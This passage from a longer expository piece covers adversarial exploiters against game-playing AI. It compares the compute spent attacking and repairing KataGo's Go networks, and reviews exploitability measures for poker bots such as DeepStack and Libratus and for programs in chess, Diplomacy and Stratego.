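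The figure also leaves out the benefit of reusing KataGo's code, network design and most of its training settings, which had made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient to train than earlier programs. The attackers' curriculum also relied on KataGo's published checkpoints. If a program's owner released only the final version, an attacker would have to find another way to get a randomly initialized network to start learning.

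The compute comparison also leaves out staff time. The project began after one of the eleven authors built an artificial position with a simple winning plan for Black. When KataGo played itself from that position, Black lost 40% of the time. The team therefore had reason to think KataGo had weaknesses before training began.

Training a superhuman Go program takes far less compute than went into the final KataGo network. After 513 GPU-days of training, an early KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. The finished cyclic exploiter took more than four times that compute, and the checkpoint that won 94% of its games took more than twice as much. The exploiter therefore used much less compute than the strongest KataGo, which volunteers had kept training long after it passed human level, but more than the first superhuman version. An exploiter aimed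 at that early version might have needed much less, so these figures don't show that exploiting a superhuman program takes more compute than building one.

### The cost per win

An attacker pays the discovery cost once and can then play as many games as the victim will accept. Let $D$ be the discovery cost, $N$ the number of games, $m$ the attacker's cost of playing one game and $w$ the share of games it wins:

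$$\text{cost per win} = \frac{1}{w}\left(\frac{D}{N} + m\right)$$

For the cyclic exploiter at 4,096 visits, $D$ is at least 2,223 GPU-days and $w$ is 0.973. The passing exploiter gives a rough idea of $m$, since it used the same size of network and number of visits. Its training games took about 19 GPU-seconds each, including KataGo's moves, although many were on smaller boards. With $m$ at 20 GPU-seconds, the costs are:

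| Games played | Cost per win |
|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 2.3 GPU-days |
| 100 thousand | 33 GPU-minutes |
| 1 million | 3.6 GPU-minutes |
| No limit | About 21 GPU-seconds |

If the failed experiments doubled $D$, the cost per win would nearly double after a thousand games but hardly change after a hundred million. $D$ is much smaller for later attackers because Wang and colleagues published their code and many of the games. The team's Go expert learned the attack from game records well enough to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

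The compute used to find the attack is this small per game only if KataGo keeps making the same mistake. In mid-December 2022, weeks after the first version of the paper appeared, Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training. An attacker who had planned on a million games would have had to play most of them before the new networks learned to defend the ring.

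## The cost of patching KataGo and of beating it again

David Wu repaired the ring weakness as part of KataGo's ordinary self-play training, in which he can start games from any position he chooses. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions based on the exploiter's strategy, so that KataGo had to play both sides of a fight over a ring. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that fooled KataGo. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent, which is still small compared with the total of about 14% of games that start from special positions.

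After the repair began, KataGo trained for several hundred million more steps before the original exploiter's win rate fell sharply, and eventually that exploiter stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, which had trained on ring positions for five months. This took 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of the original attack. The new exploiter, which still used a ring attack, won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with the original's 97% against the unrepaired KataGo.

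### Three more exploiters

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Judging by the amount of training data, these had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network. Both play at a superhuman level with only 64 visits. In the table, "new compute" covers only the training each attack added to an existing exploiter, while the share also includes that exploiter's earlier training.

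| Exploiter | KataGo network | New compute (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's compute | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | May 2023 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Gift | December 2023 | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Continuous | December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Big | May 2024 | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues started the gift exploiter from the original exploiter's 164 GPU-day checkpoint, which had not yet learned the ring attack, hoping it would find something new. Instead of using rings, it gets KataGo to give up two stones in order to capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this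 reason. The consequences appear within a few moves, so more search usually prevents the mistake, and the exploiter's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

Tseng and colleagues trained the continuous exploiter for several months in 2023, starting from the May 2023 exploiter and repeatedly switching its opponent to the newest KataGo network. It still attacks rings, but it builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that Wu's repair had left fewer shapes that worked.

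In February 2024, Wu added positions from both exploiters to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift exploiter lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. This repair took effect faster than the first one.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 exploiter further, against the repaired May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days it was winning with a larger, oblong ring. They stopped the run while its win rate was still rising, because practice games against a deeply searching KataGo needed more and more compute. This exploiter also beat the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous exploiter. The weakness it uses was therefore probably there before the February repair, which had not removed it.

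The team's Go expert also copied these attacks by hand after studying the game records, as he had with the original attack. He beat the December network with the big exploiter's method on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The continuous exploiter's method took him more than 20 attempts, at 512 visits. He managed the gift attack only against KataGo without search.

### Both ratios for one round

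Training the big exploiter and the exploiters it was developed from took 3,671 GPU-days, 9% of the 41,511 used to train the May 2024 network. An attacker who already has the May 2023 exploiter needs only the last 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the network's total.

The patch-cost ratio also needs the cost of the repair, which is harder to pin down. KataGo's training grew by about 15,600 GPU-days between May 2023 and May 2024, but nearly all of this went into ordinary games that made KataGo stronger in general. Nobody has published the compute used on ring positions alone. The share of games that started from them gives a rough figure:

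| What counts as the repair | GPU-days | Patch-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% of the year's training | 12 | 23 |
| 0.3% of the year's training | 47 | 6 |
| All of the year's training | 15,623 | 0.02 |
| 0.3% of the training, plus finding the gift and continuous attacks | 2,842 | 0.1 |

The 0.3% row is probably closest to the compute used for the repair itself, since the share had grown to a few tenths of a percent. Games that start partway through may also take less compute than full ones, which would lower the repair's total and raise the ratio. Counting the whole year's training makes the attack's compute look tiny by comparison, but KataGo's developers would have done most of that training anyway.

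The last row matters most for a developer who has to find attacks without help. Wu got his ring positions free, some from hobbyists and others from exploiters that researchers had trained and told him about. If he had needed to find the gift and continuous attacks himself before patching KataGo against them, the whole repair would have taken nearly ten times as much compute as the exploiter that then beat the patched version.

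The ratio of attack compute to repair compute also changes a lot from round to round. In the first round, KataGo's training grew by about 2,800 GPU-days between the last network trained without ring positions and the one from May 2023. If the repair took 0.08% to 0.3% of that training, it used 2 to 8 GPU-days, so the 1,155 GPU-day attack gives a ratio of roughly 140 to 500. The continuous and big exploiters started from the same network, but the continuous one took almost four times as much new compute. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its long series of practice opponents and bad luck with the shape it settled on, and do not think the December network was harder to beat.

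### Nine rounds of repair and attack

Wu repaired KataGo a few times over a year and a half. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether many rounds of repair and attack in quick succession would use up the available attacks. They began with the unrepaired June 2022 network and the original ring exploiter. In each round, they first trained KataGo further, with 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. Once KataGo's win rate leveled off, they froze it and trained the exploiter until the exploiter won most of its games at a chosen search depth or used up its compute budget.

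The overall patch-cost ratio was about 18, but the rounds differ widely:

| Round | Repair (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Attack ÷ repair | Most visits KataGo used in attack training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 27 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 27 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 149 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 72 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 25 | 64 |
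| 8 | 32 | 308 | 10 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 12 | 512 |

The repairs took an average of 31 GPU-days, close to the estimates for Wu's repair in the previous table. With each repair, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games at 256 visits against the targeted exploiter, although it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the earlier exploiters, because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds.

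Some of the low ratios come from attacks that the researchers cut short. In rounds 6 and 8, the exploiters practiced against a KataGo with at most 16 visits, and they did poorly when it searched more. Finding an attack on a deeply searching KataGo in every round would have taken more compute. In round 4, by contrast, the researchers estimate that about 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days went on practice opponents the exploiter did not need. The first repair also ran longer than necessary, since KataGo's win rate leveled off after 14 of the 61 GPU-days. Correcting only these two figures would raise the overall ratio from 18 to 20.

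After all nine repairs, the last exploiter still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the victim, if the victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes the original exploiter and the first eight attacks, which the repairs depended on. KataGo's own training and the nine repairs took 21,963 GPU-days, and the exploiter took a third as much. An attacker who already had the eighth exploiter would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days of training, or 3.6% of the 28,296.

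All nine exploiters attack rings. They differ in the size and position of the ring and in what they build inside it. These differences were enough to defeat a program that had just learned to beat the previous exploiter.

### Fresh exploiters against the last repair

The exploiters in this experiment had trained against every version of the victim. An outside attacker would probably have access to only the final version, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more exploiters against that version alone.

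One exploiter started from the 164 GPU-day checkpoint, as the gift exploiter had. It rediscovered the ring attack, and its training took 1,401 GPU-days in total, 5% of the victim's. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original exploiter and trained for another 211 GPU-days. It passes on its first few moves before building a ring, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

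Both exploiters can beat a victim that uses 512 visits without searching more than it does. They normally use 600 visits, but when the researchers cut them to 64, the first still won more than half its games and the second did as well as before. Both won some games even with no search.

The repairs therefore protected KataGo mostly when it searched deeply. At 256 visits, the first fresh exploiter was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original exploiter had reached that level against the unrepaired KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the original had won 97% of games, but neither fresh exploiter had much success. Longer training might have helped them. The original exploiter also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search, and the ninth exploiter shows that such a method exists against the repaired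 program too.

The repairs also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66% of its games against the unrepaired network it came from. It remains far stronger than any human, and some of the decline may have come from leaving out many features of KataGo's usual training. Most people use KataGo to analyze normal games, so Wu has to weigh weaker ordinary play as well as compute. He devoted a few tenths of a percent of the training games to ring positions, compared with the 18% devoted to exploiters in the experiment.

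### Networks of a different design

The ring attack also works against other strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. These programs and KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighboring points on the board. That would fit Wu's idea that KataGo misjudges rings because it passes information from stone to stone. Each layer of a transformer, the design used in most language models, can relate any part of the board to any other, so it might process the whole ring at once.

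Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer through self-play, without any ring positions. They estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals with about 32,000 visits and at a superhuman level with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other because of a difficult opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed until Wu added positions from it to the training.

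The original exploiter had not been trained against the transformer but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer's weakness appeared early in its training and did not fade as it got stronger. It misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, where it had much less to process. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that misjudges rings the same way. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

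This further training took 73% as much compute as the transformer's own training. The percentage is high mainly because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, so it is little evidence of how well transformers resist attack. The compute figures for both runs are estimates for well-configured training. The researchers used a slow number format for most of the work, so the attack actually took 711 GPU-days and the transformer's training took 1,247.

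A mixed design has done better in a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. ResTNet and a purely convolutional network of the same depth were trained on a million games between strong human players. Each then played the original ring exploiter 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and ResTNet lost 24%.

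This suggests that the mixed design handles rings better, since neither network was specially trained on them. It doesn't show that ResTNet would resist an attacker, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new exploiter against it. KataGo's repaired networks did even better against the original exploiter, which could no longer beat them at all, but they still lost to retrained exploiters.

KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks of their own. AI Sensei told customers of its Go analysis service, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, that these networks misread fewer complicated fights at about the same speed. This is a seller's claim about ordinary analysis, not about resistance to exploiters. KataGo also became stronger at ordinary Go between 2022 and 2024, but exploiters kept beating it.

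### Who pays to find the next attack

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage over defenders in Go. Adversaries trained with the same method beat all three defenses the researchers tested, often with a small fraction of the victim's compute. The researchers also found that stopping any known attack took much less compute than finding it, and they think that defending against enough known attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

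Both findings can be true because the repair figures leave out the search for the attack. A developer who learns of each attack soon after its discovery needs only a few dozen GPU-days to stop an exploit that took the attacker hundreds or thousands to find. KataGo has been in this position since 2022 because the people attacking it published their work. An attacker who wanted to win money or games would keep the exploit secret, and the developer would then have to find it independently or notice it from lost games.

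The nine-round experiment gives an idea of how much compute a developer needs if it has to search for attacks itself. The original exploiter, the first eight attacks and the nine repairs took about 6,600 GPU-days, of which the repairs were only 4%. The ninth attack took 1,005 GPU-days. Counted this way, the patch-cost ratio is 0.15 instead of 18, which strongly favors the attacker. But the developer's work stops more than one attacker. The fresh exploiters hardly ever won at 4,096 visits, and the ninth exploiter won at that setting only after inheriting eight rounds of training that an outsider would not have.

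How long the developer must keep patching KataGo depends on how many attacks remain. Adding training positions seems to have fixed KataGo's play in the difficult opening, which is a limited set of moves in one corner. Rings involve far more cases, because they can be large or small, contain safe space or none, and surround stones that are alive, dead or undecided. In the attacks on KataGo's own networks, the compute used to train a new ring exploiter fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then 293. Three attacks are too few to call this a trend, and the attackers were also improving their training settings. But the compute required has not yet risen, as it should if new attacks were becoming harder to find.

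An exploit can also carry over from one repaired program to another. The ninth exploiter won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had never trained against that network. In the other direction, the continuous exploiter won only 5% of its games against the program from the nine-round experiment. Training against many exploiters may therefore protect a program better than including a small share of ring positions in its training, but leave it weaker in ordinary play.

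Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to help the defender. One is to find attacks with less compute. Finding them took up most of the compute in their experiment, so a developer could then train against many more. The other is to learn more from each attack. A human player who has seen one ring attack can defend against nearly all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. KataGo has trained on many kinds of ring without learning this rule.

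## Measuring how exploitable a poker, chess or Go program is

An exploiter that beats KataGo shows that KataGo has a weakness, but not how much an ideal exploiter could win. Measuring that requires an exact best response, which computers can calculate in small games. In no-limit poker, chess and Go, researchers have to use approximate best responses, which may miss weaknesses.

### Working backward from the end of the game

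Many researchers test their methods on Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting. It has 936 information sets, according to *StratFormer* (2026), which uses it as a test game. An information set is a situation as one player sees it, including the player's own card and the bets so far but not the opponent's card.

A program finds the best response to a fixed policy by starting from the last decisions in the game and working backward. At each of the exploiter's information sets, it uses the opponent's policy to calculate how likely each hidden card is, given the bets so far. It averages the result of each action over those cards, keeps the action with the highest average and moves back one decision. When it reaches the start of the game, it has the complete best response. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes about 30 microseconds in Leduc poker.

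Larger games have far more decisions. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and researchers can still compute exact best responses with effort. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips they have left, which raises the figure to more than $10^{160}$, too many for any computer to go through. Go is about as large, although it has no hidden information.

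### Looking one step ahead in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a shortcut called local best response, which needs no training. At each decision, it infers which cards the opponent probably holds, looks one action ahead and uses a simple rule to value what comes after.

In hold'em, each player has two private cards, so there are 1,326 possible hands. Local best response starts by treating all hands as equally likely, except those that contain its own cards. After each action $a$ by the opponent in situation $s$, it multiplies the probability of each hand $h$ by the chance that the opponent's policy $\sigma$ would take that action with that hand:

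$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)$$

It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the opponent has a strong hand 20% of the time, a medium hand 50% and a weak one 30%, and bets with 90% of strong hands, 20% of medium ones and 30% of weak ones. After a bet, the chance of a strong hand rises from 20% to 49%.

Next, the method values each action as if neither player will bet again. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the chips needed to call and $w$ the chance of winning if the hand is played out. For a bet of size $a$, let $f$ be the chance that the opponent folds and $w'$ the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Folding is worth zero, and the other actions are worth:

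$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\right]$$

An exploiter has a 40% chance of winning a pot of 400 chips, with nothing to call. Checking (passing without a bet) is worth 160 chips. If the opponent would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 400, and the exploiter beats the remaining hands 25% of the time, the bet is worth $240 + 0.4 \times (200 - 300) = 200$ chips, so the exploiter bets.

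Because local best response plays legal poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on how much the opponent can lose, but the bound may be far too low. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a bot that always calls. The best response to this bot is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above half. This wins about 50 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand).

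When allowed to bet in any round, local best response won 34 big blinds per hand from this bot, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and nothing when it could only fold or call. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) scores exploiters by the share of the best response's winnings that they collect, which gives 68%, 98% and 0% for these three cases.

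### Competition bots that would lose less by folding

Lisý and Bowling then tested bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Developers build these bots by solving a smaller version of the game in advance. Card abstraction puts hands of similar strength into one group, and the bot plays every hand in a group the same way. Betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets some other amount, the bot translates it into one of those sizes.

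The table shows how much local best response won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and includes a later test of the program DeepStack. Negative numbers mean local best response lost. A bot that folds every hand loses 750, and professionals consider 50 a good margin.

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 options, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
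| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

The three competition bots all use card abstraction, and each lost more than three big blinds per hand in at least one setting. They would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Most of the loss appears in the middle column, where the exploiter uses only bet sizes that such bots nearly always include in their simplified games, so translation errors can't explain most of it. Lisý and Bowling attribute it to card abstraction.

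Matches between the bots had not revealed how exploitable they were. The top three in 2016 finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind of one another. Slumbot came second and Act1 third, although local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1. The winner was not tested with local best response because its developers could not support the evaluation in time.

This method requires no training, so an attacker who can use it needs almost no preparation for a new victim. Playing is slower. With 56 options, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours, or about 29 seconds per hand, with 10 to 20 batches running at once on a 24-core machine. The attacker also needs gray-box access to query what the bot would do with every hand it might hold. Slumbot's and Act1's developers built an interface for this. An opponent at an online table would see only the bets and the cards shown at the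 end.

### A weakness that the test missed

Lisý and Bowling tested a bot called Full Cards to separate the effects of card abstraction and betting abstraction. It treats every hand individually, but its model of the game includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. Local best response, when limited to those same bets, lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the bot. An exact best response under the same limits won 90, so the bot had a real weakness that local best response missed.

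The bot also had a much larger weakness outside its simplified game. With 56 options, local best response won 2,403 per hand, because Full Cards responded poorly to bets it had to translate into that game. A few unfamiliar sizes were enough to win 1,849. The bot would have looked safe if Lisý and Bowling had tested only bets from its simplified game.

### DeepStack under the same test

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that solves a small part of the game at each decision, using the actual cards and bets, rather than preparing a complete strategy in advance. A neural network estimates the value of everything beyond that part. The program therefore doesn't have to treat an opponent's unfamiliar bet as a familiar one.

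DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand after an adjustment for luck. Local best response also lost to DeepStack, by between 383 and 775 thousandths of a big blind per hand in four settings. One of those settings targeted the round where DeepStack relies most on its network's estimates.

Exploitability can't be below zero, so a negative result doesn't show how exploitable DeepStack is, but it is evidence against particular weaknesses. The 56-option test had exposed the translation errors of Full Cards but lost heavily to DeepStack. Local best response had also won thousands from every bot with card abstraction. DeepStack therefore probably has neither translation errors nor card-abstraction errors on a comparable scale. Moravčík and colleagues claim no more than this, and suggest that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated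 search.

They also prove a theoretical limit. If the network's errors stay below $\epsilon$ and the program runs $T$ rounds of its solving algorithm at each decision, then its exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. This would hold against every exploiter, including ones nobody has tried. However, the DeepStack that played the professionals considered only a few bet sizes at each step to save time, and the proof does not cover that shortcut.

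### Learning the best response

Local best response looks one action ahead and assumes that betting stops, a rule of thumb that makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues kept its main advantage, access to the opponent's policy, and replaced the rest with parts that work in other games: a tree search and a neural network that estimates how the game will end.

Before each move, the search samples a possible hidden state, such as the opponent's cards, from those that fit the game so far. It then explores continuations much as the later KataGo exploiter does, sampling the opponent's moves from the opponent's actual policy. When it stops, the network estimates the result. The exploiter plays many games this way and trains the network on its searches and the final scores.

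Timbers and colleagues could compare the learned exploiters with exact best responses in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with dice, and the exploiters did nearly as well. But learning is very inefficient for small games. In Leduc poker it took about 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation. A large training run used 68 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, for a day.

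In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. They found an exploit at every search budget they gave the replica, though the attacker needed more training as the budget rose. The exploit relied on how the game is scored at the end, so it resembles the passing attack on KataGo more than the ring attack. We can't tell from this result whether the replica also had weaknesses in the middle of the game.

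### No wins to learn from in chess

The same method failed in chess. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against checkpoints from different stages of a chess program's training. One learned to beat an early checkpoint, but those trained against later checkpoints never won a game, so they had learned nothing after 100,000 training updates.

An exploiter that learns from game results needs those results to vary. If it loses every game, clever moves and blunders get the same score, so training can't steer the network toward the better ones. Whether a winning line against the later checkpoints required 40 exact moves or only ten, an exploiter that starts with nearly random moves is unlikely to complete it by chance.

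The chess result is therefore weak evidence about the chess program. How weak depends on the chance that the search would have succeeded if an exploit existed. Let $p$ be the probability of an exploit before the search and $q$ the chance that the search finds an existing one. After a failure, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose someone is initially 80% sure that an exploit exists. If the search finds existing exploits 90% of the time, a failure should lower that to 29%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, a failure should lower it only to 78%. The chess exploiter's success against the early checkpoint does little to raise $q$ for the later ones, because the early program was weak enough to sometimes lose to a beginner.

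The KataGo attack is a reason to keep $q$ low for short searches. The ring exploiter needed 164 GPU-days to beat KataGo even when KataGo played without tree search, so a team with a budget of 100 GPU-days would have reported a failure. The exploiter also trained against a curriculum of early KataGo checkpoints so that it would not lose constantly.

For the board game Diplomacy, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) started its exploiters from a copy of the victim's network. An exploiter that begins as strong as its victim wins some early games, which gives it something to learn from. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tried both a copied start and a method that treats the victim as a black box. Copying requires the victim's weights, which an outside attacker may not have, and it might leave the exploiter with the victim's blind spots.

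A slow victim is a different problem, because the exploiter has to play it many thousands of times. The 2020 Diplomacy agent searched before each move, so the researchers trained a fast network to imitate it and attacked that copy instead. They think the original is almost certainly less exploitable than the copy. The exploiter's score against the copy is therefore not a lower bound on the original's exploitability, whereas a score against the original would be. The 2021 project sped up its training enough to attack a searching agent directly.

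### A Stratego champion looks for weaknesses

Stratego is a two-player war game in which each side arranges 40 pieces in secret, so a player has far more to guess than in poker. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stratego program called Ataraxos. Its developers tested it against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated player in the game's history. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could repeat anything that worked. He had three weeks and 20 games to find a weakness, and was paid $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

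This was a stricter test than DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, faced in 2022. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website, but its opponents did not know they were playing a program, or that its policy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the top-ranked players. The opponents there were also stronger, so exploitation may not explain the whole difference.

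Twenty games against an expert is a small search compared with the ring exploiter's million games, and years of human play had not uncovered KataGo's weakness. Niemeijer's single win shows that one person couldn't find a reliable exploit in three weeks. A trained exploiter might do better, or it might learn nothing, as happened in chess.

Ataraxos also cost very little to train, so an attack on it has to cost less to count as cheap by comparison. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of training at less than $8,000 for Ataraxos and $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Their DeepNash estimate implies a price of about $2 per TPU-hour. At that price, the 68 TPUs that Timbers and colleagues used for a day would cost around $3,300, although the chips may not be the same. That would be about 0.1% of DeepNash's training cost but at least 40% of Ataraxos's. The development-cost ratio can therefore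 rise because developers learn to train agents more efficiently, even if the agents are no harder to exploit.

### Newer tests of hidden-information agents

Some recent projects train exploiters as a routine check. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training small networks against fixed checkpoints of it. In the three-player game, a separate exploiter was trained for each seat against two unchanging copies of Solly. Against a checkpoint with only 10,000 steps of training, the exploiters gained an average of about 1.0 per round. As in chess, beating such an early checkpoint doesn't show how well the method would find weaknesses in a strong one.

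Each of these exploiters is tailored to one version of its victim. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) point out that a small change in a strategy can cause a large jump in the best response to it, so an exploiter may have to learn again from scratch. One of their methods trains a network that takes the victim's strategy as input and outputs a response. The two train together, the strategy to reduce the exploiter's gain and the network to increase it. This gives a developer a built-in attacker, though its strength is limited by what the network can learn.

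Exact measurements of exploitability are still mostly limited to small games. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast game simulators, reports exploitability for Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker, but judges agents in six other games by their results against one trained opponent. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) also computes exploitability only in its smaller games and uses win rates in the others. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves.

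Good results in small games may not carry over to large ones either. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that small games reward precise play in a few recurring situations, while large ones require good play in situations the agent has never seen. It proposes board games in which players can't see each other's moves. Agents can learn these games in minutes or hours on ordinary hardware, and the games are just small enough to compute exploitability exactly, although writing an efficient program to do so is difficult.

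Exact tests can also reveal problems that matches would probably miss. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tested several methods that let agents do extra computation before each decision, including the one behind Ataraxos. The agents started with strong strategies for Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a bidding card game. One of the other methods, a form of re-solving, seemed to make the strongest strategies slightly more exploitable, even when it had more time. The paper attributes this to noise in the estimates that the extra training relies on. A strategy that is already close to perfect has little left to gain, so even small errors can make it worse.

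## Libratus, AlphaStar and the Dota 2 bots: finding exploits and repairing them

Most of the programs in the previous section stayed the same while researchers tested them. Developers can also repair an agent while opponents are still probing it, or search for its weaknesses before outsiders do. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, repaired part of its strategy every night during a 2017 match. DeepMind used three quarters of the machines that trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, to train internal exploiters. OpenAI repaired one bot for the video game Dota 2 between matches, and later gave the public four days to look for weaknesses in another.

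### Libratus: up to three repairs a night

In January 2017, four professionals who specialize in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand and finished ahead of each of the four.

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually follows a precomputed strategy called the blueprint. The blueprint covers a limited set of bet sizes, so Libratus rounds any other bet to a nearby size, as the easily exploited Full Cards did. Later in the hand, Libratus doesn't need to round because it solves the rest of the hand during play, much as DeepStack does. In a poker game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, this method lowered it from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

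The overnight repairs dealt with the rounding that remained. After each day's play, a module called the self-improver selected three of the professionals' most common bet sizes in the first betting round, based on how often each was used and how far it was from the nearest size in the blueprint. If the blueprint contained bets of $100 and $200, a $150 bet would be a better candidate than an equally common $101 bet, because rounding distorts it more. The self-improver computed a strategy for the play after each of the three bets, and in the morning it added those that had become accurate enough to use.

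Brown and Sandholm chose to repair three weaknesses a day because their computers, which included machines at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, could typically repair that many in 24 hours. That allowed fewer than 60 repairs in the whole match. The article doesn't report how many processor hours the repairs took, so readers can't calculate a patch-cost ratio from it.

Libratus's self-improver mostly computed strategies meant to hold up against any opponent. It did not try to exploit the professionals' mistakes, since a program that adjusts to one opponent usually becomes easier to exploit. KataGo, by contrast, trained on examples of an attack and then lost to variations on it. Libratus's repairs also filled gaps in the blueprint and left the rest unchanged, so they should not have weakened its ordinary play.

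### What a professional could learn in a day

Luck made it hard for the professionals to tell whether a new bet size was working. The significance level that Brown and Sandholm report implies that one hand's result has a standard deviation of roughly 14 big blinds. Each professional played about 1,500 hands a day, so one player's daily average would have a standard error of about 0.36 big blinds per hand, more than twice the margin by which Libratus won the match.

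A professional could learn more by watching how Libratus replied to a bet, but the reply might change by the next morning. The self-improver repaired the replies to the bets the professionals used most, so it didn't have to identify which bets were succeeding. When Libratus began solving the rest of a hand, it also raised or lowered all its own bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%, so the professionals kept facing slightly different situations.

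Opponents who knew the selection rule could have wasted the three nightly repairs by often betting unusual amounts and saving their most effective bet size for large pots. The self-improver only added bet sizes in the first round, so it could not have repaired other kinds of weakness.

The organizers paid the four professionals who searched for weaknesses in Libratus, guaranteeing each $20,000 and splitting another $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four. A weakness that all four exploited equally would have earned them nothing extra.

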